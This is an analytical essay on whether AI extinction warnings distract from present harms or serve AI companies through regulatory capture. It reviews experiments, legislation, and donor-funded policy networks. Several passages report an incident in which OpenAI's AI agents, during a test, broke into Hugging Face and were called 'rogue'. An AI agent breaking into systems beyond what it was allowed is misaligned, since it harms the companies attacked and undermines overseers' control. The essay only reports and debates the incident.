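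In the most recent version of this argument, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) treat the fear of AI as a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage that greatly exceeds the harm that provoked it. In Cohen's cases, politicians and other authorities usually turn the public against a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic reverses this pattern, because the people raising the alarm run the companies that make AI. They argue that debates about whether a future system might escape human control push aside questions about energy, water, working conditions and data ownership.

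Their best example is the break-in at Hugging Face. They say that calling the agents "rogue" made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of machine behaviour, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety should have applied. Their warning about language is fair, since people set up the test and chose its safeguards. But advocates who fear catastrophe also blamed the company. Kokotajlo complained that so few rules bound it, and METR asked for independent investigations.

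Luccioni and LaCroix also report facts that fit their argument poorly. Opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and San Francisco, New York state and Thailand temporarily halted construction. That same year, warnings of extinction reached their largest audience. The opposition might have been stronger without those warnings, but Luccioni and LaCroix don't show that.

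### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

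Participants in three groups read five headlines each, with short introductory texts. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's about immediate risks, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated different outcomes. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They came to think this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they used all three questions.

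The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
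| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly. The rise was statistically significant in the first experiment, so reading about extinction may have made people more worried about AI in general. Participants in the third experiment, whatever they had read, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so,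 but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is in the direction the distraction argument implies and only just misses statistical significance. The third experiment didn't reproduce it. That experiment was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, so its result deserves more weight. Its published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely but a small one is possible. Half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, which might also explain some of the difference in results.

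Reading a few headlines once is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. And participants don't have to choose between the two kinds of harm when they rate them. They can give both nine out of ten, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to pick. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. For example, a committee chair might schedule a hearing on extinction after meeting a famous scientist, even if voters' concerns haven't changed.

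### Money and bills

Evidence about institutions is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased, and that funders continued to support AI ethics organisations. This rules out a collapse of interest, but ChatGPT made people more curious about every aspect of AI, so interest in ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

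On research money, Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety research. The sum shows that the field is well funded, but not that AI ethics lost funding. If an effective altruist donor gave less to AI safety, they might buy malaria nets instead of paying for audits of facial recognition. Müller and Spielkamp's other example, the British government's Alignment Project, is more relevant because it uses some public money, which officials could have spent on other AI research.

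The record in Congress provides little support for the claim about legislative time. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, wrote that members had introduced dozens of AI bills and most had gone nowhere. Special Senate forums had produced few concrete recommendations apart from more investment in AI. If extinction had taken over the agenda, bills about it should have advanced while the others stalled. Arnold and Toner blame the industry's lobbyists, who opposed both kinds of bill, and this explanation fits the record better.

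In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as disruptive.

His objection points to a subtler kind of distraction, in which a government discusses present harms but reserves its strictest requirements for other dangers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers. But as Luccioni and LaCroix point out, its reporting requirements for developers applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The kind of software that misidentified Reid needs only a tiny fraction of that, so the requirements did not cover it.

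### What would show crowding out in a legislature

According to the distraction argument, present harms would have received more attention if fewer people had talked about extinction. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers need a comparison to test this.

A simple count of bills can hide a loss of attention to present harms. Suppose two similar states each consider 20 bills a year on present harms. In one, a senior legislator takes up the fear of extinction, and the next year the state considers 22 such bills. In the other, nobody does, and the state considers 30. The first state's increase seems to show no distraction, but the larger increase in the second suggests that the first would otherwise have considered eight more bills. This comparison works only if both states would otherwise have followed the same path, which a researcher could test by checking whether their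 totals moved together in earlier years.

Shares can mislead in the other direction. If a committee holds ten hours of hearings on present harms and then adds ten on extinction, the share for present harms drops from 100 to 50 per cent, even though they still get ten hours. Evidence of crowding out would have to show that present harms got fewer hours than they would have without the hearings on extinction.

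Bills take little effort to introduce, so the study should instead count hearing hours, committee votes, laws passed, and the money and staff assigned to enforcing them. The researcher should also record which companies and systems each law covers, since Biden's order would look balanced otherwise. Committee calendars and interviews with staff could show whether a particular bill was displaced by another. The study would also have to account for lobbying, since industry opposition is the likelier cause if both kinds of bill fail together. The distraction argument becomes much more convincing if bills on present harms stall mainly where bills on catastrophe advance.

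The same data could also show the opposite, that legislators drawn in by an interest in extinction then take up fraud or discrimination. Müller and Spielkamp make no comparison of this kind, and neither do Luccioni and LaCroix or Swoboda and colleagues, so confident claims on both sides go beyond the evidence.

### Shared demands and difficult alliances

AI ethics researchers and safety advocates want many of the same rules. Arnold and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list several.

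- Independent auditors would test AI systems, and the government could buy only systems that had passed.
- Companies would disclose their training data, internal test results and methods of managing risk.
- A public body with powers to investigate would keep a record of AI incidents, as already happens in aviation.
- Developers of unreasonably dangerous systems would be liable for the damage.
- Governments would hire more people who understand AI and pay for better ways of measuring what it can do.

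They argue that the feud helps companies that oppose all of these, and note that one venture capitalist's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. Safety researchers have also argued that the two causes support each other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan wrote that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Müller and Spielkamp suggest one way this could happen: human rights violations weaken democracy, and weakened democracies can't cooperate against existential threats.

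However, AI ethics researchers and safety advocates can both call for audits while wanting different rules. The researchers may want to check whether hiring software rejects qualified women, while the advocates may want to check whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. A law that required audits only of the most powerful models would satisfy the advocates but would not cover the hiring software. The two groups can agree more easily on liability, because the same rule can apply to a wrongful arrest and a cyberattack.

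The two sides have sometimes tried to cooperate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, give as examples open letters that asked the European Union to include general-purpose models in its AI Act, called for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI. The Act does cover general-purpose models, though the letter requesting this is only one possible reason. Since August 2026 it has also required companies to mark AI-generated content, according to Luccioni and LaCroix. The pause letter and a statement by Bender, Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had both called for something similar in 2023, when the two groups were otherwise attacking or ignoring each other. Each side could support such rules for its own reasons, without accepting the other's view of extinction.

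Lasting alliances are harder, partly because the two sides disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and therefore about what is urgent. There is also a lot of resentment between them. Bristow and colleagues report that some AI ethics researchers lost professional standing for raising concerns about discrimination, often at companies that now spend heavily on safety, and that some people in AI safety dismissed those concerns as "pet issues". Safety researchers object to being called alarmists and to being accused of taking their ideas from eugenics. The subject was so sensitive that Bristow and colleagues withheld several of their references and thanked nobody by name.

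Some critics, such as Müller and Spielkamp, think real dialogue is impossible until longtermists give up the calculations that let extinction outweigh everything else. But Bristow and colleagues think most people would cooperate in return for reasonable concessions. Some AI ethics researchers, for example, want an admission that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

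## Do the warnings serve the AI companies?

Talk of extinction could benefit AI companies in several ways, and critics often run them together. They make three charges.

- The hype charge is that warnings advertise the product. If a model might be powerful enough to end humanity, it must be powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in.
- The capture charge is that fear leads to rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't.
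- The liability charge is that warnings help companies escape responsibility, either by putting the blame on the machine or by replacing lawsuits with a government approval process.

The charges can conflict. In a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks accused the companies of wanting protection from competitors and lawsuits. But he also wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. If he is right about the market, telling customers that nobody can fully control a model is a poor way to sell it.

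### How a safety rule can protect large firms

In regulatory capture, firms shape the regulation meant to restrain them so that it benefits them instead. It can happen in five steps.

1. An accident or a warning makes the public want protection.
2. Legislators need technical advice, and the largest firms have the experts and lobbyists to supply it.
3. Those firms recommend duties that they already perform or can easily afford, such as audits, licences and written safety plans.
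4. Smaller competitors pay about as much to comply, out of much lower revenue. Some leave the market and others never enter it.
5. The agency comes to depend on the remaining firms for information and staff, so it has little reason to change the rules.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Executives sometimes admit that rules favour their companies. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) reports that when Congress was considering rules for social media in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply but a smaller one might find it harder.

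Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares AI with American meatpacking. The big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public, and Congress extended inspection. The packers fought mainly over who would pay the inspectors, and persuaded Congress to keep using taxpayers' money. Their smaller competitors now had to meet the federal requirements too. The example supports the capture charge, but it also shows why capture is little evidence about whether a danger is real, since the packers' profits from inspection didn't make uninspected meat any safer.

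In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason they could repeat in public and the bootleggers gave them money, without the two groups having to conspire or even meet.

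In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the large companies are the bootleggers. But an executive who fears his product and also profits from the rules he recommends is both, which makes his motives hard to judge.

Whether a company gains from a rule depends on how much the rule costs it and how much it holds back rivals. Suppose a company with sales of $50 billion a year spends $100 million a year complying with an audit law. If the law keeps out rivals that would have taken 1 per cent of those sales, the company keeps $500 million and is $400 million ahead. If the law also delays its products and costs it another 2 per cent of sales, or $1 billion, it is $600 million behind. The example ignores the cost of making the extra sales. A company looking for protection should therefore prefer rules that add paperwork to rules that delay products, unless the delay hurts its rivals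 more.

### Andreessen and Sacks

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, applied Yandle's model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI threatened humanity, and his bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He warned that the bootleggers usually get what they want from such alliances.

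He later said that officials in the Biden administration had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and had advised him not to fund AI startups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account, which is partly a paraphrase of private meetings. Even if the account is accurate, it shows what some officials wanted but not whether the companies had asked for it.

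In May 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, aimed the charge at Anthropic. He said on a podcast that the company had a habit of publicising "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were reasonable worries, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

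In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard but had backed the state law because Congress was slow.

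By August 2026 the dispute was over a proposed body that would test models before release, based on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

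In his September post, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI, which he said dominated the most advanced part of the market, would earn goodwill if they slowed down without a law requiring it. If they didn't, the public would know that the talk of slowing down was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. But he also said that slowing down would be good business after the Hugging Face break-in, because customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits. On this view, the companies would be acting selfishly whether or not they slowed down.

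### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered in October 2026 that all these stories are "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

If the warnings were a sales pitch, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried. But the AI Impacts survey found widespread concern among researchers, most of them academics. Bengio, who has never run a big AI company, turned to campaigning in 2023. Some people have also given up money to speak. Kokotajlo put about $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. (He has an interest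 too, since his company is betting on a different approach from the large language models that alarm his colleagues.)

The dates also fit Alexander's account. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others on how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that a race between developers might lead them to neglect safety, and he hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is close to what he proposes now. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

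Alexander's evidence has weaknesses. He says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. People who leave a company may go on to careers in advocacy, where raising alarm also benefits them. Early fear can also become part of a business. OpenAI and Anthropic both presented themselves from the start as the careful developers, which helped them recruit staff and raise money from people who shared their concern.

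A larger problem is that Alexander mostly answers an accusation of lying, which many critics don't make. A commentary in Dossier, a right-wing newsletter, says that most "doomers" are "genuinely sincere", but that they want their own circle in charge of AI and would let the leading companies shut out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* accepts that Amodei may mean well but still asks who benefits. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, who heads the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, says he thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies also have a commercial conflict of interest.

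People can sincerely hold a belief that leads them to support self-serving rules. An executive who thinks that only careful companies can be trusted with AI will naturally favour rules that leave it to companies like his own. Amodei's statements from 2013 and 2017 are good evidence that he believes what he says about the danger, but we can't infer from them what laws he would recommend if he ran a small company that published open models.

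### Are warnings good advertising?

Some warnings are much better advertisements than others. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company worried about hackers could read this as a reason to buy. In the summer of 2026, Altman offered to sell OpenAI's products to electricity companies while warning them that AI might attack the grid, according to Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026). By contrast, Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence doesn't promote a product, and it gives customers a reason to hesitate.

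Investors might react differently from customers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also promote a technology's extraordinary power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) says that insiders who give such warnings are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The warnings didn't stop people from investing. Wilcox, in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, reports that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. But its sales had grown enormously, and none of these critics separates the effect of the warnings from that of the sales.

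The warnings have also hurt the companies. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who takes the risks seriously and distrusts the executives, thinks that Altman's predictions of mass job losses brought in investors but also contributed to the public backlash against data centres. A national poll in the autumn of 2026 found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development slowed or stopped. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the day Axios published those staff warnings. The timing suggests a link, but one morning's trading is weak evidence for it.

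A company that tells a government its product is dangerous may also persuade the government to take control of it. Reason reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned the export of two of Anthropic's newest models on national security grounds. Anthropic's warnings may have made the ban easier to justify, though officials could have concluded that the models were dangerous by testing them.

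Mowshowitz thinks that the companies' treatment of their employees counts strongly against the charge that the warnings are hype. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with AI company staff about existential risk, but most of the speakers had already left their companies. Mowshowitz says that current staff face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to talk, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear would surely encourage them to speak. But a company might also want to control which warnings get out, publishing a carefully worded essay by its chief executive while discouraging staff from saying that nobody has a plan.

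The publicity could help the companies even if nobody intended it to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long thought that the industry exaggerates what its models can do. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that campaigners who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it would soon transform the world. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that the people who build AI gain authority because interviewers treat them as the experts on its dangers and pay much less attention to outside critics such as Bender. Neither argument depends on the companies' motives, but both leave open how much the companies benefited.

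### Which laws the companies supported

If strict rules protect large companies, we would expect those companies to support them, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a Croatian report that draws on Gizmodo, says that Anthropic opposed the bill, which oversimplifies the company's position.

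Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it became law. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it", and Meta called it a step in the right direction. So the largest companies resisted or merely tolerated the two laws that, according to the charge of regulatory capture, should have helped them. Technology companies and investors also put more than $100 million into super PACs that favour light regulation.

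Anthropic's support is harder to interpret. The company had already proposed a similar transparency framework, so SB 53 may have required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing or planning to do. A law that makes competitors copy a company's existing practices can help that company even if it hurts no startups. In that case, the disadvantaged rivals would be OpenAI, Google and Meta rather than the small firms Sacks said he was defending.

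OpenAI has since changed its position. According to Malone News, the company published an essay on 9 September 2026 in which Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills. He wrote that the "policy window" was open and that the company intended to use it. This is how a firm would behave after a scare if it wanted to write its own rules, but also how it would behave if it had just watched its agents break into another company and expected the government to act soon.

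The laws' thresholds also weaken the claim about startups. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Clark said simple rules with such thresholds could benefit the whole industry. Townhall objects that an approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and keep startups out, but a startup whose models fall below the threshold wouldn't need approval.

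The threshold helps a rival much less if it is close behind the leaders. In September 2026 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and they cost less to run. A rule that held back open models near the frontier could therefore protect the part of the market where OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money. Anthropic's long campaign to stop sales of advanced chips to China raises the same suspicion. Wilcox counts it as part of an effort to rig the market, while Amodei defends it on national security grounds. The controls could both weaken a rival and protect the United States, so we can't judge whether they are wise from Anthropic's profits.

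### Slowing down without a law

A company that took Sacks's advice and slowed down alone would lose some of its lead. If open models are about four months behind, a six-week delay could let them close about a third of the gap. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would therefore ask for a rule that bound everyone, but so would a company that wanted a cartel. We can't infer the company's motive from the request alone.

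A company's voluntary sacrifices are better evidence. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI postponed its public offering until 2027, which delayed its access to a large source of money, though companies also postpone offerings for other reasons. But both companies kept releasing their most advanced models, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, points out. Anthropic released two in November.

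Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair. The voluntary delays are enough to reject the claim that the warnings are only a pretext, but they were too short to show how much profit either company would give up.

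The cartel charge is also a legal matter, because American competition law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. Companies that jointly decided how fast to improve their models could be sued. Amodei wrote in September that this is why it would be helpful for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Townhall treats the sentence as the best evidence for Sacks's case, arguing that it shows Amodei knows such talks would look like a cartel without the government. But wanting to obey the law is also a good reason to ask officials to take part. A regulator could reduce the danger of collusion by publishing the limits, explaining the safety reason for each one and forbidding any discussion of prices or customers.

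Who pays the evaluators also matters. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large has a reason to keep the client happy. That incentive would be weaker if a public body collected fees from the whole industry and used them to pay evaluators.

### Blame and liability

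Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes" product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Townhall adds that an audit costs a large company roughly the same however much harm its product does, while the cost of liability rises with the harm. It also says that Amodei did not mention liability in his September essay.

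His November essay did, and in it he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which is hard to reconcile with the charge. Approval could still help a company in practice, because its lawyers could tell a jury that the model had passed every official test. Legislators can address this by stating in the law that passing a test is no defence. Some advocates also want more liability. The researcher Alex Turner asked for it in a statement for a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, along with protection for whistleblowers and rapid reports of incidents.

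Public warnings may even make lawsuits against AI companies easier to win. A company can often escape liability for a danger it couldn't have foreseen, but that defence is much weaker if its chief executive has published essays about the danger. A legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

Blaming the machine probably affects public opinion more than the courts. Luccioni and LaCroix argue convincingly that the word "rogue" draws attention away from the people who set up OpenAI's test. But nobody can sue an AI agent, so a court would have to ask what those people did.

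### Critics on the left and right

Critics on the left and right often agree about the companies' motives but want opposite laws. Right-wing critics such as Sacks mostly fear a government agency that would work with a few large companies against everyone else. These critics would rely on competition, open models and lawsuits.

Critics on the left are more likely to object that the companies are offering too little. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation to change the incentives that drive the race, but not on terms set by the company that is winning it. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from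 Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI.

A rule could be both too weak to protect the public and too expensive for small firms. A requirement to file a 500-page safety report that nobody reads would be both, and regulatory capture tends to produce rules like that. But a critic can't consistently say that the same rule would stop the leading companies from building dangerous systems and also cost them nothing.

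The left is also divided over whether the danger is real. Jacobin calls extinction a fantasy that distracts people from the damage AI already does, while Casar's ban makes sense only if superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (6 October 2026), finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while saying it might exterminate everyone within a few years. He notes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are common both among the people building AI and among those warning about it. If both groups come from one social circle, their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, even if no company planned it.

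Safety advocates have also attacked Anthropic. In November 2026, shortly before the company went public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public while it weakened its safety promises and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories included Soares of MIRI and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, but also Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known supporter of faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the nonprofit had signed too. The statement doesn't specify which regulation was self-serving, and its signatories would probably have disagreed about that. Still, it is hard to claim that the whole safety movement works for Anthropic when several of the movement's best-known organisations tried to damage the company's reputation just as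 it was seeking money from the public.

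## Money and staff: objections to the funding and reach of advocacy groups

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the AI safety movement. Critics say these donors have bought more access to lawmakers than the public realises. Advocates make the same complaint about the investors and executives who fund their opponents.

### How a donation reaches a lawmaker

A donor can influence policy without ever meeting a politician. It usually takes four steps.

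1. The donor gives money to a nonprofit, such as a think tank, a fellowship programme or a campaign group.
2. The nonprofit pays people. A fellowship programme might cover an adviser's salary in a senator's office, while a think tank employs researchers.
3. Those people supply what a busy office lacks, such as briefings, draft bills and the names of experts who could testify.
4. The lawmaker decides what to use.

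Donors can also try to reach lawmakers through the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how safety groups began paying online video creators. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on this. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but one video it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million. Paid creators don't always share the funder's view. Hank Green, whom ControlAI paid, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

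### The Horizon fellows

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government, and other groups run similar programmes.

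The fellows worked in some of the offices with the most influence on AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Open Philanthropy also had ties to companies that the new laws would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its staff sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

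Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently, but didn't answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said the OpenAI grant was for safety research and gave it no shares, and that its employee had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into his charitable work. He would then gain nothing personally, but his charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

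Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that fits poorly with part of Horizon's reply. The document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that Horizon chose only people who shared that interest. But even without rejecting anyone, a programme can end up with like-minded fellows if most of its applicants already share its founders' concerns.

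The article gives better evidence of access than of influence. Senators' offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows and that the senators made their own decisions. One fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and another on a law about computer chips. Critics expected licensing to benefit Anthropic, among other companies, but Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June because it looked like "picking winners". Three years later, Congress still hadn't passed a licensing law.

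Zwetsloot said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary, because government offices should have their own permanent experts. Many of the programme's critics agree that Congress lacks them. If Congress paid for more experts of its own, donors would have less to offer it.

### RAND and the Biden order

RAND, the policy institute whose researchers later examined extinction scenarios, received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, with $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. That September he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic.

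In April, the month of the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document wasn't final and that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

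President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. The Daily Beast later wrote that RAND, with $25 million in funding from Open Philanthropy, had "heavily shaped" the order. The publication has since corrected the article on whether RAND drafted the order, and the article now also says that RAND "helped consult and guide" it. Helping to write an order is a larger role than advising on one, which is ordinary work for a think tank.

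The order's reporting rules for very large models suited people who feared catastrophe, but the order left out the licensing system Alstott had proposed. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, so they could probably have reached its staff without any donor's help. That makes the grants a weaker explanation for RAND's access, though it may not reassure people who worry about a small circle of advisers moving between government and think tanks.

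RAND's own staff disagreed about the movement's ideas. Marek Posard, a sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement for faster AI development was "particularly helpful" to policymakers. But he said RAND encouraged diversity of thought and wasn't set up to let anyone push an ideological agenda.

### Christiano's appointment

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the US AI Safety Institute under Biden's order to develop ways of testing advanced models. In early 2024, The Daily Beast, relaying an earlier VentureBeat report, described a "mutiny" among NIST staff over plans to rush Paul Christiano into a job there. It blamed Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, for the haste, and said Christiano thought the odds of AI eradicating humanity were about even.

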